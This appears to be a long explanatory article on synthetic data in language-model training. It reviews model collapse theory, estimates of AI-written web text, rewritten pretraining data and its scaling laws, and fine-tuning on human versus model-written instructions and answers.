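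Human data can stop this. If 10% of each training set consists of human poems, half of them in free verse, the share of rhyme settles at about 79%. That is still far from the original balance, so a model can be stable but much less varied than the people it learned from. A quality score based on the same users' choices would reflect the improvement but not the loss of variety.

### How little human data is enough?

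In May 2026, a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), reported that a single data point from outside could prevent collapse "in all cases". The underlying paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. In its more careful preprint, *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) write that the benefit of outside data depends on the model and on the source of the data.

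Their theory covers exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson distribution (which describes counts, such as calls per hour). A maximum-likelihood fit to such a model depends only on certain averages of the data. If all the data come from the previous model, the expected change in these averages is zero, so they drift at random until they get stuck, like the frequency table in the last section. In a Poisson model, the average gets stuck at zero.

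One outside example in each generation pulls the average back enough to counteract its random drift, even among a million generated examples. With M generated examples, the outside example's pull and the variance of each random step are both proportional to 1/M, so the balance between them doesn't depend on M.

"One data point" therefore means one in every generation, and a model that avoids collapse can still learn the distribution poorly. For a Poisson model with a true mean of μ and m outside examples per generation, Jangjoo and colleagues show that the fitted mean settles into a gamma distribution. Its average is μ and its variance is μ/(2m), the same variance as a single fit to 2m real examples. With one outside example per generation, the fitted mean stays about as uncertain as an estimate from two real data points, however much data the model generates. If the true mean is 4, the fitted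 mean typically differs from it by about 1.4.

The team also showed that regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters close to preferred values, can prevent collapse without any outside data. It worked in a model of interacting magnetic spins but failed in the Poisson model with the penalty they chose. King's College London mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and describes tests on larger networks as future work. The result doesn't show that regularisation would prevent collapse in language models, which have far more parameters and don't meet the theory's assumptions.

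Other recent theory suggests that the amount of human data needed depends on the set-up. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) models repeated training as a random process and finds that it stays within a stable region if the ratio of human to generated data exceeds a threshold. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that, in a wide range of cases, a model collapses in the long run only if data from an unstable source can reach it, directly or through other models. A model can train on only generated data without collapsing if its teacher has stable sources. This is similar to training a student on the output of a fixed, well-trained generator.

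### What is possible in principle?

These results assume a particular way of fitting a model. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) ask instead whether any learning method could cope with training on its own outputs. In their set-up, a language is an infinite set of valid strings, and the generator must learn to produce strings from an unknown target language. In each round it sees an example and outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid and new. With replay, an adversary can show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, as if they were examples.

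One defence is to ignore any example that matches an earlier output. But this leaves little to learn from if the generator sees almost nothing except its own outputs, and it throws away real evidence if a genuine example happens to match one of them.

Whether some other strategy can overcome these problems depends on how much we demand of the generator.

| Requirement | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
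| Succeed after a fixed number of different examples, whatever the target language | None; the number needed stays the same |
| Succeed after a number that may depend on the target language | Success becomes impossible for some infinite lists of candidate languages |
| Succeed eventually, once every valid string has a chance to appear | None if the candidates can be put in a list; harmful for some larger collections |
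| Settle on a whole candidate language that contains only valid strings | Success can become impossible even with finitely many candidates |

To meet the first requirement, the generator limits its outputs at the start so it can collect enough genuine examples. Racca and colleagues compare such strategies to data cleaning and watermarking, which developers use to keep generated text out of training data.

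The theorems allow the generator unlimited computing power and assume the worst possible sequence of examples, so they set limits on what anyone can guarantee but don't predict how a particular language model will behave. They also ignore how often different kinds of text occur. A generator that produced only an endless series of slightly different weather reports could succeed, even if the target language were all of English.

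### How much of the web is machine-written?

The web is the most important source of LLM-generated text that enters pretraining data by accident. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for training data. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, 10% showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was 35%.

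The second figure is less certain than the first. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date the researchers could read, and those pages aren't a random selection. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably mostly by mistake. That 1% is small compared with 10% but about as large as the shares found on .edu and .gov sites in early 2026.

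*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a larger study than Pew's, estimates that nearly 25% of pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. It used several detectors on more than 5 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. Language can't explain Pew's lower estimate, because Pew sampled only English pages and the larger study found more AI text in English than in other languages. The gap could come from differences in the samples, the detectors or the definitions of an AI page.

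On either estimate, the web looks much more like accumulation than replacement. Older human pages remain online, people still write new ones, and many of the flagged pages are probably human texts that a chatbot edited. Generated text is also most common on pages that few others link to, so developers who favour widely linked sites will collect less of it.

Strong model collapse is harder to dismiss, because it requires only a constant share of mismatched data. In Dohmatob and colleagues' regression, a 10% share would leave an error floor equal to 1% of the generator's own error, and a 25% share would leave about 6%. These figures don't carry over directly to language models, and filtering could lower them. But the generated share is higher than average among newer pages, and older human pages can't help a model learn about events after 2022.

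## Does generated text make pretraining worse?

Some machine-written pages reach pretraining data by accident, but developers also add generated text on purpose, usually for a single round of training. Whether this helps depends largely on where the content comes from. Text that rewrites human documents usually improves a model when developers mix it with ordinary web text. Textbooks that a model writes from an outline have produced worse results, and a model trained only on them can do worse than one trained on raw web pages.

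### How the two kinds of text are made

Kang and colleagues used Mistral 7B to generate both kinds of text. It rewrote web pages of up to 2,000 tokens as Wikipedia-style articles or as questions and answers, and the rewrites averaged about 550 tokens.

The generator wrote the textbooks from outlines alone, each for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts. Chapters were about 450 tokens long and often had exercises. In the baseball textbook, the outline for chapter 2 includes an overview of the Orioles' key injuries. Unless the outline also names the injured players, the generator has to recall them from its training or make them up.

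More recently, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting pages into four formats that look less like articles: a maths problem with a worked solution, a list of frequently asked questions, a table followed by a question, and a step-by-step tutorial. The paper's samples show that a small generator can follow such instructions very loosely. From an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams, the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 produced a "maths problem" that asks who Williams was and involves no calculation. It also made a table of his celebrity clients, then answered a question about the table with a list that includes Danny Thomas, who isn't in the table.

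### A thousand models and an unfiltered baseline

Kang and colleagues pretrained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared web text, each kind of generated text, and mixtures with one third or two thirds generated text. The score was the average loss on 15 collections of human text, including books, patents, court opinions and film subtitles. To predict results for larger runs, they fitted the formula

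loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated separately for each mixture. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Versions of the formula with only one of the shrinking terms, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the loss of the largest runs to within about 0.4%.

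| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewrites only | No clear gain; predicted to fall behind in larger models |
| One third rewrites | Same loss with 5 to 10 times fewer tokens, at larger data budgets |
| Two thirds rewrites | Similar to one third, but slightly worse for larger models |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens, but the lead shrinks as models grow |
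| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |

A speed-up of 5 to 10 times can reflect a fairly modest difference in loss. Suppose E is 2.0, β is 0.3 and a model has a loss of 2.5 after 10 billion tokens. Training it on 100 billion tokens would lower the loss only to about 2.25, so a mixture that reached 2.25 after 10 billion tokens would count as ten times faster.

The speed-up also leaves out the computation needed to generate the text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) estimate that training takes 6 operations per token for each of the model's parameters, while rewriting takes 4 for each of the generator's parameters. If a 7-billion-parameter generator writes a third of the text for a 1-billion-parameter model, generating the text takes more computation than training the model, and the total is about 2.6 times that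 of training on web text. A speed-up of 5 to 10 times in tokens is then only about 2 to 4 times in computation, unless developers reuse the rewrites for other models.

More importantly, the human data were unfiltered Common Crawl, so an unknown part of the gain may come from cleaning that an ordinary filter could also have done.

The results bear on strong model collapse, the prediction that a constant share of mismatched data puts a floor under the error. Kang and colleagues estimate that almost every training set with generated text has a lower E than web text alone, though they contradict themselves about sets made only of questions and answers. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes that the real data match the test data. Raw web pages are a poor match for court opinions and patents, so they have a floor of their own. The estimates are also in some tension with Kang and colleagues'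 statement that the textbook results show the patterns that model collapse predicts. Textbooks did worse than raw web text at the sizes they tested, but by their own estimate an infinitely large model would do better on textbooks, although this extrapolates a long way from 3 billion parameters.

### A comparison with filtered web text

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, used much better human data. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The strongest human dataset was DCLM, a filtered web collection, with 13.77. Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote from topics, scored 10.33. A half-and-half mixture of maths rewrites and human text scored 15.31. (These aren't percentages of correct answers. DCLM scores 3.9 on WinoGrande, where guessing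 would get half the questions right.)

The matched control, however, is FineWeb-HQ rather than DCLM, because both the rewrites and the human half of the mixture came from it. FineWeb-HQ is a set of web pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational, and it scored 11.82 on its own. Rewriting half of the data therefore added 3.5 points, which put the mixture 1.5 points above the best human dataset in the study.

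Chance is unlikely to explain this result. In a separate check, Niklaus and colleagues trained models of four sizes, using nine combinations of random seeds for each size. Replacing half of FineWeb-HQ with table rewrites added 4.7 to 5.2 points, while the standard deviation between runs was below 0.5.

They also trained models on the rewrites alone. The table shows the average score and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

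| Format | Average, rewrites only | Average, half human text | HellaSwag, rewrites only | HellaSwag, half human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.20 | 15.31 | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 | 6.63 | 7.70 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 | 6.05 | 7.38 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 | 6.39 | 7.71 |

Mixing helped every format, though for maths problems the difference in the average is within the noise. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that training on rewrites alone is suboptimal, and they warn of model collapse, though that term is an odd fit for one round of training. Their results are more favourable to generated text than this suggests, since all four sets of rewrites did better on average than the human pages they came from, and the maths problems also beat DCLM.

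The losses were on tests of common sense. Without web text, HellaSwag scores fell below FineWeb-HQ's 7.51 for every format, and scores on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about objects, fell below FineWeb-HQ's for three of the four. Niklaus and colleagues also report that training on rewrites mixed with web text trails DCLM on these tests, which they attribute to the lack of unstructured language in the rewrites. The educational source text is a simpler explanation for much of that gap. FineWeb-HQ itself scores well below DCLM's 9.25 on HellaSwag, while training on the pages with the lowest educational ratings gives 8.95. When the team mixed tutorials with DCLM instead, the HellaSwag score rose to 8.87.

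The team never mixed two human sources, such as FineWeb-HQ and DCLM, as a control, so some of the advantage of mixtures over a single human dataset may come from added variety rather than from the generated text itself. But mixing can't explain why training on the rewrites alone worked better than training on FineWeb-HQ.

### Do the rewrites just resemble the tests?

Benchmarks consist largely of questions, and so do many rewrites. A model trained on billions of tokens of questions and answers may have learned the format of the benchmarks without learning much more about the world.

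The FinePhrase results, named after the dataset Niklaus and colleagues released, give this suspicion some support. SQuAD v2, a benchmark of questions about passages, makes up one twelfth of the average score. Maths rewrites raised the SQuAD score from DCLM's 42.56 to 53.81, which alone accounts for 0.9 points of their 1.5-point lead in the average. Niklaus and colleagues say that one must separate data quality from alignment with benchmark formats, but they don't measure the two separately.

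They tested 12 rewriting prompts under the same conditions. The four that produce questions or problems beat FineWeb-HQ by 3.0 points on average. The other eight, which produce things like a summary, a tutorial or a continuation in the same style, beat it by an average of 1.4 points. So perhaps half of the gain from the question prompts has nothing to do with the question format. This estimate is rough, since the prompts differ in other ways and one of the eight brought no gain.

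Human text in a conversational format can help test whether format explains the benefit of generated text. *BeyondWeb*, a report by Datology AI, which sells data curation, describes models trained on web text with different shares of dialogue, such as forum answers and customer support pages. Raising the share from 3.67% to 50% improved average benchmark accuracy from 43.2% to 44.1%. In a related experiment, the company started with 10 billion tokens of good web text and either repeated it or added rewrites of the same pages. Accuracy was 45.5% with repetition and 49.2% with rewrites. If both results are right, format explains only a modest part of the benefit, although generated quizzes are much more like exams than human support pages are.

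The best evidence against the suspicion comes from a test that should favour human text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured loss on held-out pages from the same web collection as the human training data, instead of using benchmarks. They had only 200 million tokens of web text for a model of 300 million parameters. After they tuned the number of repetitions and other settings, the best model trained on human text alone had a loss of 3.55. Adding up to 32 Wikipedia-style rewrites of each page lowered the loss steadily to 3.41, a drop in perplexity from about 35 to 30. By their estimate, a model without rewrites would need 1.48 times as much human text to match this. Joining the rewrites of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64.

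Leaked test questions are another concern. Niklaus and colleagues searched for documents that share a sequence of ten words with a benchmark question and found 735 per billion tokens in the rewrites, compared with 841 in FineWeb-HQ and 365 in DCLM. These rates are low, but a rewriting model might reword test questions, and this search would miss the reworded versions.

### How much generated text to mix in

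Kang and colleagues recommend using about 30% rewrites, and this advice is often repeated. They trained about 400 further models to find the best share of generated text. They report that the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was roughly 30% at all model and dataset sizes, while the best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% towards 30% as models and datasets grew. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and increased with scale. The 30% figure is less precise than it sounds, because they list no shares between 20% and 50% for this search.

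By contrast, Niklaus and colleagues found that scores, averaged over their four formats, rose from 15.1 with 10% rewrites to about 16.8 with 60%, then stayed level up to 80%.

The two results probably differ because the tests do. Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from the FinePhrase dataset and fitted a scaling law in which E depends on the share of rewrites R:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

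The λₙ term raises the loss when human text is scarce, and the λₛ term raises it when rewrites are scarce. The ρ values describe how well each kind of text can stand in for the other. If neither could replace the other, both ρ values would be zero and E would be lowest at R = λₛ / (λₙ + λₛ). For a test that depends twice as much on human text as on rewrites, the best share of rewrites would then be one third. Each test has its own λ and ρ values, so no single share is best for all of them.

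| Study | Test | Best share of rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on human text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on human text, largest run | 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Answers to knowledge and common-sense questions | Approaches 77% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60% to 80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Maths and code | 100% |

Roberts and colleagues include the computation used for generation when they calculate the best share of generated text. On human text, the best share was under 10% for their smallest runs and rose with the computing budget, partly because rewriting takes little computation relative to training a large model. They then trained four models with about 33 times as much computation as the largest runs used to predict the best share. The model with the predicted 32% did better than those with 0%, 50% and 100%.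 Its loss was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for human text alone.

### How large the generator needs to be

A surprisingly small model seems to be enough for rewriting training text. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was better for training than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion one and did worse on Wikipedia-style rewrites. Datology AI reports accuracies of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% with generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues put the size needed even lower, at about 1 billion parameters.

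Their breakdown by test makes that last claim less convincing. These are the results for maths rewrites by Google's Gemma 3 models. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Generator size | Average | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

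On maths, the subject of the rewrites, scores improved with each increase in generator size. The 1-billion-parameter generator has the highest average only because of its exceptional SQuAD score. Without that test, the largest generator would be slightly ahead. A developer who wants a model to be good at maths might reasonably pay for the larger generator. Niklaus and colleagues themselves found that 4 billion parameters worked better than 1 billion for a more demanding prompt, in which the generator plans before it rewrites.

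A more accurate generator did not always produce better training data. SmolLM2 got 57% of the equations in its maths rewrites right, and 23% of those rewrites contained no digits. Qwen 3 got 79% right and almost always followed the format. Yet across all four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 and those trained on Qwen's averaged 14.49. Niklaus and colleagues credit SmolLM2's greater variety, since 76% of Qwen's maths rewrites began with the same ten characters. But Falcon 3's text was also repetitive, with 476 distinct openings in 10,000 samples compared with SmolLM2's 1,897, and it gave the second-best results of the six generators. SmolLM2's makers had trained it specifically on rewriting tasks, which may matter more than variety.

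### Does the student just learn what the generator knows?

The model that generates the text has usually been trained on far more human text than the student model will be. Its rewrites can pass on some of that knowledge, and when they do, comparing them with human text partly measures the effect of more human data.

This clearly happened with code in Roberts and colleagues' experiment. Their human text was educational web pages with little programming in it, while SmolLM2, the generator, had trained on large collections of code. At the largest budget, replacing all the human text with rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. So a model can learn programming from another model's output, but a developer with access to human code would have started from a much better baseline.

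When Datology AI used a Llama model to continue human documents, training on the resulting data gave 46.2% accuracy, the same as training on an equal amount of fresh human text. Repeating the original documents instead gave 45.5%. The company acknowledges that the continuations could have added knowledge from Llama's own training.

Ruling this out requires a generator that learns from the same text as the student. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They trained a model to write one from the other, then used it to generate a large new corpus. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on both the original and generated text consistently beat one that repeated the original text 20 times. The first model still did worse than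 one with access to 20 times as much unique human text.

Roberts and colleagues also tested generators of the same size as their students, using 5 billion tokens of human text. Adding rewrites beat the best result from human text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters, so a stronger generator is helpful but not necessary.

The same distinction may explain why generated textbooks have done poorly. Kang and colleagues' generator had to write chapters without a source. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead grouped related documents, planned a table of contents and assembled the generated sections into books. Models given these books in mid-training scored 1.17 points higher on average than models given separate rewrites of documents from the same pool. Splitting the books into independent sections lowered scores by 1.02 points, even though the text was the same.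 With Llama 3 8B, the generated books also led to better results than human-written books. The textbook format doesn't seem to be the problem if the generator has good sources.

### Larger models and longer training

Most of these experiments are small by industrial standards, and the evidence on larger scales is mixed. Kang and colleagues predict that generated text becomes less favourable as models grow. Niklaus and colleagues found no such decline between 500 million and 6.2 billion parameters, but they trained every size on the same 21 billion tokens.

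Longer training may reveal the weaknesses of repetitive generated data. Datology AI trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and reports that BeyondWeb, its own dataset of varied rewrites, kept extending its lead over plain web text, while competing generated datasets levelled off or got worse. It also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb data reached the same accuracy 7.7 times faster than one trained on the web collection RedPajama. That comparison favours BeyondWeb, because RedPajama is only lightly filtered and the company made its rewrites from a high-quality part of DCLM.

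Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, report that gains from generated data level off at around 300 billion tokens. They trained existing Llama models further on generated maths questions and answers, and describe the work as a study of post-training, so the figure is not a limit on pretraining. Their largest dataset had 4.5 billion tokens, so the 300 billion figure is an extrapolation to 67 times that amount. They measured accuracy only on maths problems.

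In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained with generated text outperformed one pretrained on repeated human text, and instruction tuning both models did not erase that lead. Generating the text took 19% of the total computing time.

### What developers disclose

Several developers say they pretrain on generated text, but they usually don't show what it contributed. The K2 Team disclosed using 10 trillion generated tokens, which is unusually large among disclosed amounts. Niklaus and colleagues cite reports on Phi-4, Nemotron 3, Qwen3 and Trinity Large as evidence that recent models used hundreds of billions of such tokens. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft argues in its Phi-4 report that generated text is especially good for reasoning, but concedes that it can be weak on facts and increase hallucination.

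Some claims about industry practice have weak evidence behind them. Datology AI names Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models that used rewriting heavily or gained from it. Its source for Grok is an announcement that xAI planned to use an upcoming model to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", which doesn't show that xAI did so or that it helped.

A strong model trained on trillions of generated tokens shows that pretraining can work with a substantial share of such text. It doesn't show that the generated text helped, because the model also differs from its competitors in size, computing budget, filtering and later training. The same model trained on human text might have been better or worse. Developers may also have too little good human text for a run of that length, in which case the useful comparison is with training on the human text they have more than once.

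*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the report on the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B, includes a matched test of a kind developers rarely publish. Before mid-training, the team compared extra training on 10 billion tokens of human web text, of questions and answers generated from the same documents, and of a mixture of the two. Average scores on six benchmarks rose from 0.373 to 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439 respectively. None of the six was a reading test like SQuAD, where Niklaus and colleagues saw their largest gains. The team chose the human text because it gave slightly better results on general knowledge and maths.

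## Are generated instructions and answers worse for fine-tuning?

A fine-tuning example pairs a request with an answer, and the evidence differs for each. Requests from real users seem to train a chatbot somewhat better than model-written ones. But models trained on a good model's answers usually do better than models trained on human answers. Lambert writes that generated data "has largely won" for instruction data, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Lambert dates this change to GPT-4-class models, because earlier ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo were too unreliable. Much of the generated data in Das and colleagues' instruction experiment came from those earlier models.

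### How models write instructions

The best-known early method is Self-Instruct (Wang et al., 2023). As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it starts with a pool of human-written instructions. In each round, a program draws a few human-written and a few generated instructions from the pool and shows them to a model as examples. The model writes new instructions and answers, a filter removes the weak ones, and the rest go into the pool for the next round. Stanford researchers used a similar method with GPT-3.5 to build Alpaca, a dataset of about 52,000 examples.

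Magpie, a later method from Xu and colleagues, needs no examples. A developer gives a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible request. The developer then submits that request as a normal prompt to get an answer. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses the same technique to collect 100,000 instructions, assuming they resemble those in the model's own fine-tuning data. If so, Magpie's instructions reflect what developers chose to train on, which may be narrower than what people ask.

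### Does it matter who wrote the instruction?

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) varies the source of the instructions while keeping the answering model fixed. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues took the opening message of each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, and removed toxic conversations and duplicates. They had Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B write new answers to the remaining instructions, about 454,000 in all. They then fine-tuned base models on these data or on Magpie's and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with equal numbers of examples.

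| Model that wrote the answers | Examples | Magpie's instructions | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Magpie) or 405B (human) | 300,000 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Ma and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the gaps in the first two rows come only from the instructions. They had more human instructions than they needed, so they had a model score the answers and kept the examples with the best ones. In the first row they kept only about the top 11%, and a random sample would have been a cleaner test. The Gemma comparison is fairer because Magpie's Gemma set was filtered too. Without this selection, the full human set with Gemma's answers scored 6.40, still well above 5.82, though it had more than twice as many examples.

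MT-Bench is also small, with 80 questions of two turns each, so a gap of 0.6 could come from a six-point improvement on one response in ten. The paper's margins of error, around 0.1, cover variation across five sampled responses per question, but not across repeated training runs or different sets of questions. The same research group collected the LMSYS conversations and wrote MT-Bench, so the test may resemble those users' requests more than Magpie's. GPT-4's bias towards chatbot style is less of a problem here than usual, since a chatbot wrote the answers on both sides.

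Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B also scored higher with human instructions when trained on the full datasets. The exception was OLMo 2 13B, which scored 6.85 with Magpie's instructions and 6.49 with human ones. It did better with human instructions in the first turn (7.50 against 7.16) but much worse in the second (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues point out that this Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations, while theirs contains only single exchanges. That difference can't fully explain the result, because the other three students trained on the same two datasets and did better in the second turn with human instructions.

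The team also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original LMSYS conversations, picking the best answer when a question had several. This model scored 4.15, compared with 6.82 when Llama 3.1 405B had written new answers. The original answers came from 25 chatbots in 2023, so the gap shows the value of a better generator, not an advantage over human answers. New answers raised the score by 2.7 points, while human instructions raised it by only 0.6 or 0.7.

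*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) also separates the effect of generated questions from that of generated answers, using datasets of equal size and three training runs for each. Replacing the original answers with a teacher model's answers led to large gains. Also replacing the questions slightly lowered accuracy on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, apparently because some of the new questions were poor.

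### Human and generated answers to the same questions

Several public datasets include human-written solutions, so researchers can have a model answer the same questions and compare the results of fine-tuning on each set of answers. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, did this with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on at most 1,000 questions per task. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new questions from the same task.

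| Task | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4's answers | Llama 2, human answers | Llama 2, GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 43.4 | 59.7 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| Competition algebra (MATH) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Python (HumanEval) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| Python (MBPP) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

GPT-4's answers were better in all ten cases and Claude's in nine, although some of the differences for Llama 2 are tiny. In the common-sense task, GPT-4 was given the correct choice and only had to explain it.

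Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, repeated the comparison with newer base models. Gemma 2 27B wrote many solutions to each problem. The team trained one student on solutions that ended in the right answer and, more surprisingly, another on solutions that ended in a wrong one. They also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. These are the accuracies in per cent.

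| Student and task | Human | Generated, right answer | Generated, wrong answer | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 30 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 22 | 29 | 26 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 40 | 49 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 47 | 45 | 46 |

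Even the generated solutions with wrong answers beat the human ones every time. But the human baseline is very weak. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 2B already scored 17% on MATH with four worked examples in its prompt, and training on thousands of human solutions did not improve on that. The human solutions are often terse because people wrote them for readers who can fill in the gaps. The team also reports each student's best test accuracy at any point in training, so every column overstates the accuracy a developer should expect. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K before training, gained little on either from any of the data.

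Comparisons of whole instruction datasets give similar results, but the evidence is weaker. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two chat versions of an open model. The version trained only on human-produced instructions did worse on some benchmarks than the one whose data included ChatGPT's output, but the two datasets also differed in other ways.

### Why a familiar answer may teach more

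Extra detail alone doesn't explain the advantage of model-written solutions. GPT-4's algebra solutions averaged 327 tokens, twice as long as the human ones, and Mistral reached 30.2% accuracy after training on them. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for even more detail, its solutions grew to about 452 tokens and Mistral's accuracy fell to 23.9%. Training on human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded step by step gave 22.3%. Very short human solutions may still be a handicap.

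Their preferred explanation is that generated answers are more familiar to the student models. Before fine-tuning, the students assigned higher probabilities to other models' answers than to human ones. On this account, training on less familiar answers has to teach the student a new way of writing as well as the method.

The paraphrasing results in the table support this, because Gemma changed only the wording of content that people had written. But the paraphrases were barely more familiar than the originals, with an average perplexity of 3.87 instead of 4.00. That difference seems too small to explain Gemma 2 9B's rise from 30% to 37%. Paraphrasing may have helped in another way, such as by making the layout more consistent.

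The most capable model doesn't necessarily generate the best training data for a given student model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested the effect of familiarity using only generated answers. They collected correct solutions to about 80,000 questions from several models and, for each question, chose the one to which the student gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5 on maths and coding tests after training on these solutions. It averaged 38.8 when trained only on answers from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest generator, and 31.7 when trained on three times as many randomly chosen answers. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for long reasoning: students learned more from their own solutions than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

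### Forgetting other skills

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, and some human-written datasets have this effect. When Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 on human explanations of common-sense answers, its accuracy on school maths fell from 35% to 13%. When they used GPT-4's explanations instead, it rose from 35% to 38%.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, traced this to individual tokens. They compared training on human solutions with training on correct solutions that the student had written itself. A third condition used the human solutions but left tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 out of the loss. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this excludes tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.4, about a fifth to a quarter of the text. Each cell in the table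 shows the relative change in accuracy on the trained task, then the average change on other tasks, in per cent.

| Student and trained task | Human solutions | Student's own solutions | Human solutions without surprising tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8 / −38.2 | +5.7 / −8.1 | 0.0 / +0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8 / −36.7 | +9.1 / −1.7 | +7.8 / −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2 / −34.7 | +1.6 / +3.1 | +3.2 / −0.2 |
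| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8 / −14.1 | +9.6 / +0.3 | +6.4 / −0.3 |

Training on the human solutions hurt the students even on the task the solutions came from. The students were chat models that their developers had already trained on a great deal of instruction data, and a few thousand terse solutions pulled them away from ways of answering that worked. The last column shows that most of the human text was harmless. Skipping the text a model finds unlikely is a less impressive way to teach it, though, because the model then changes very little.

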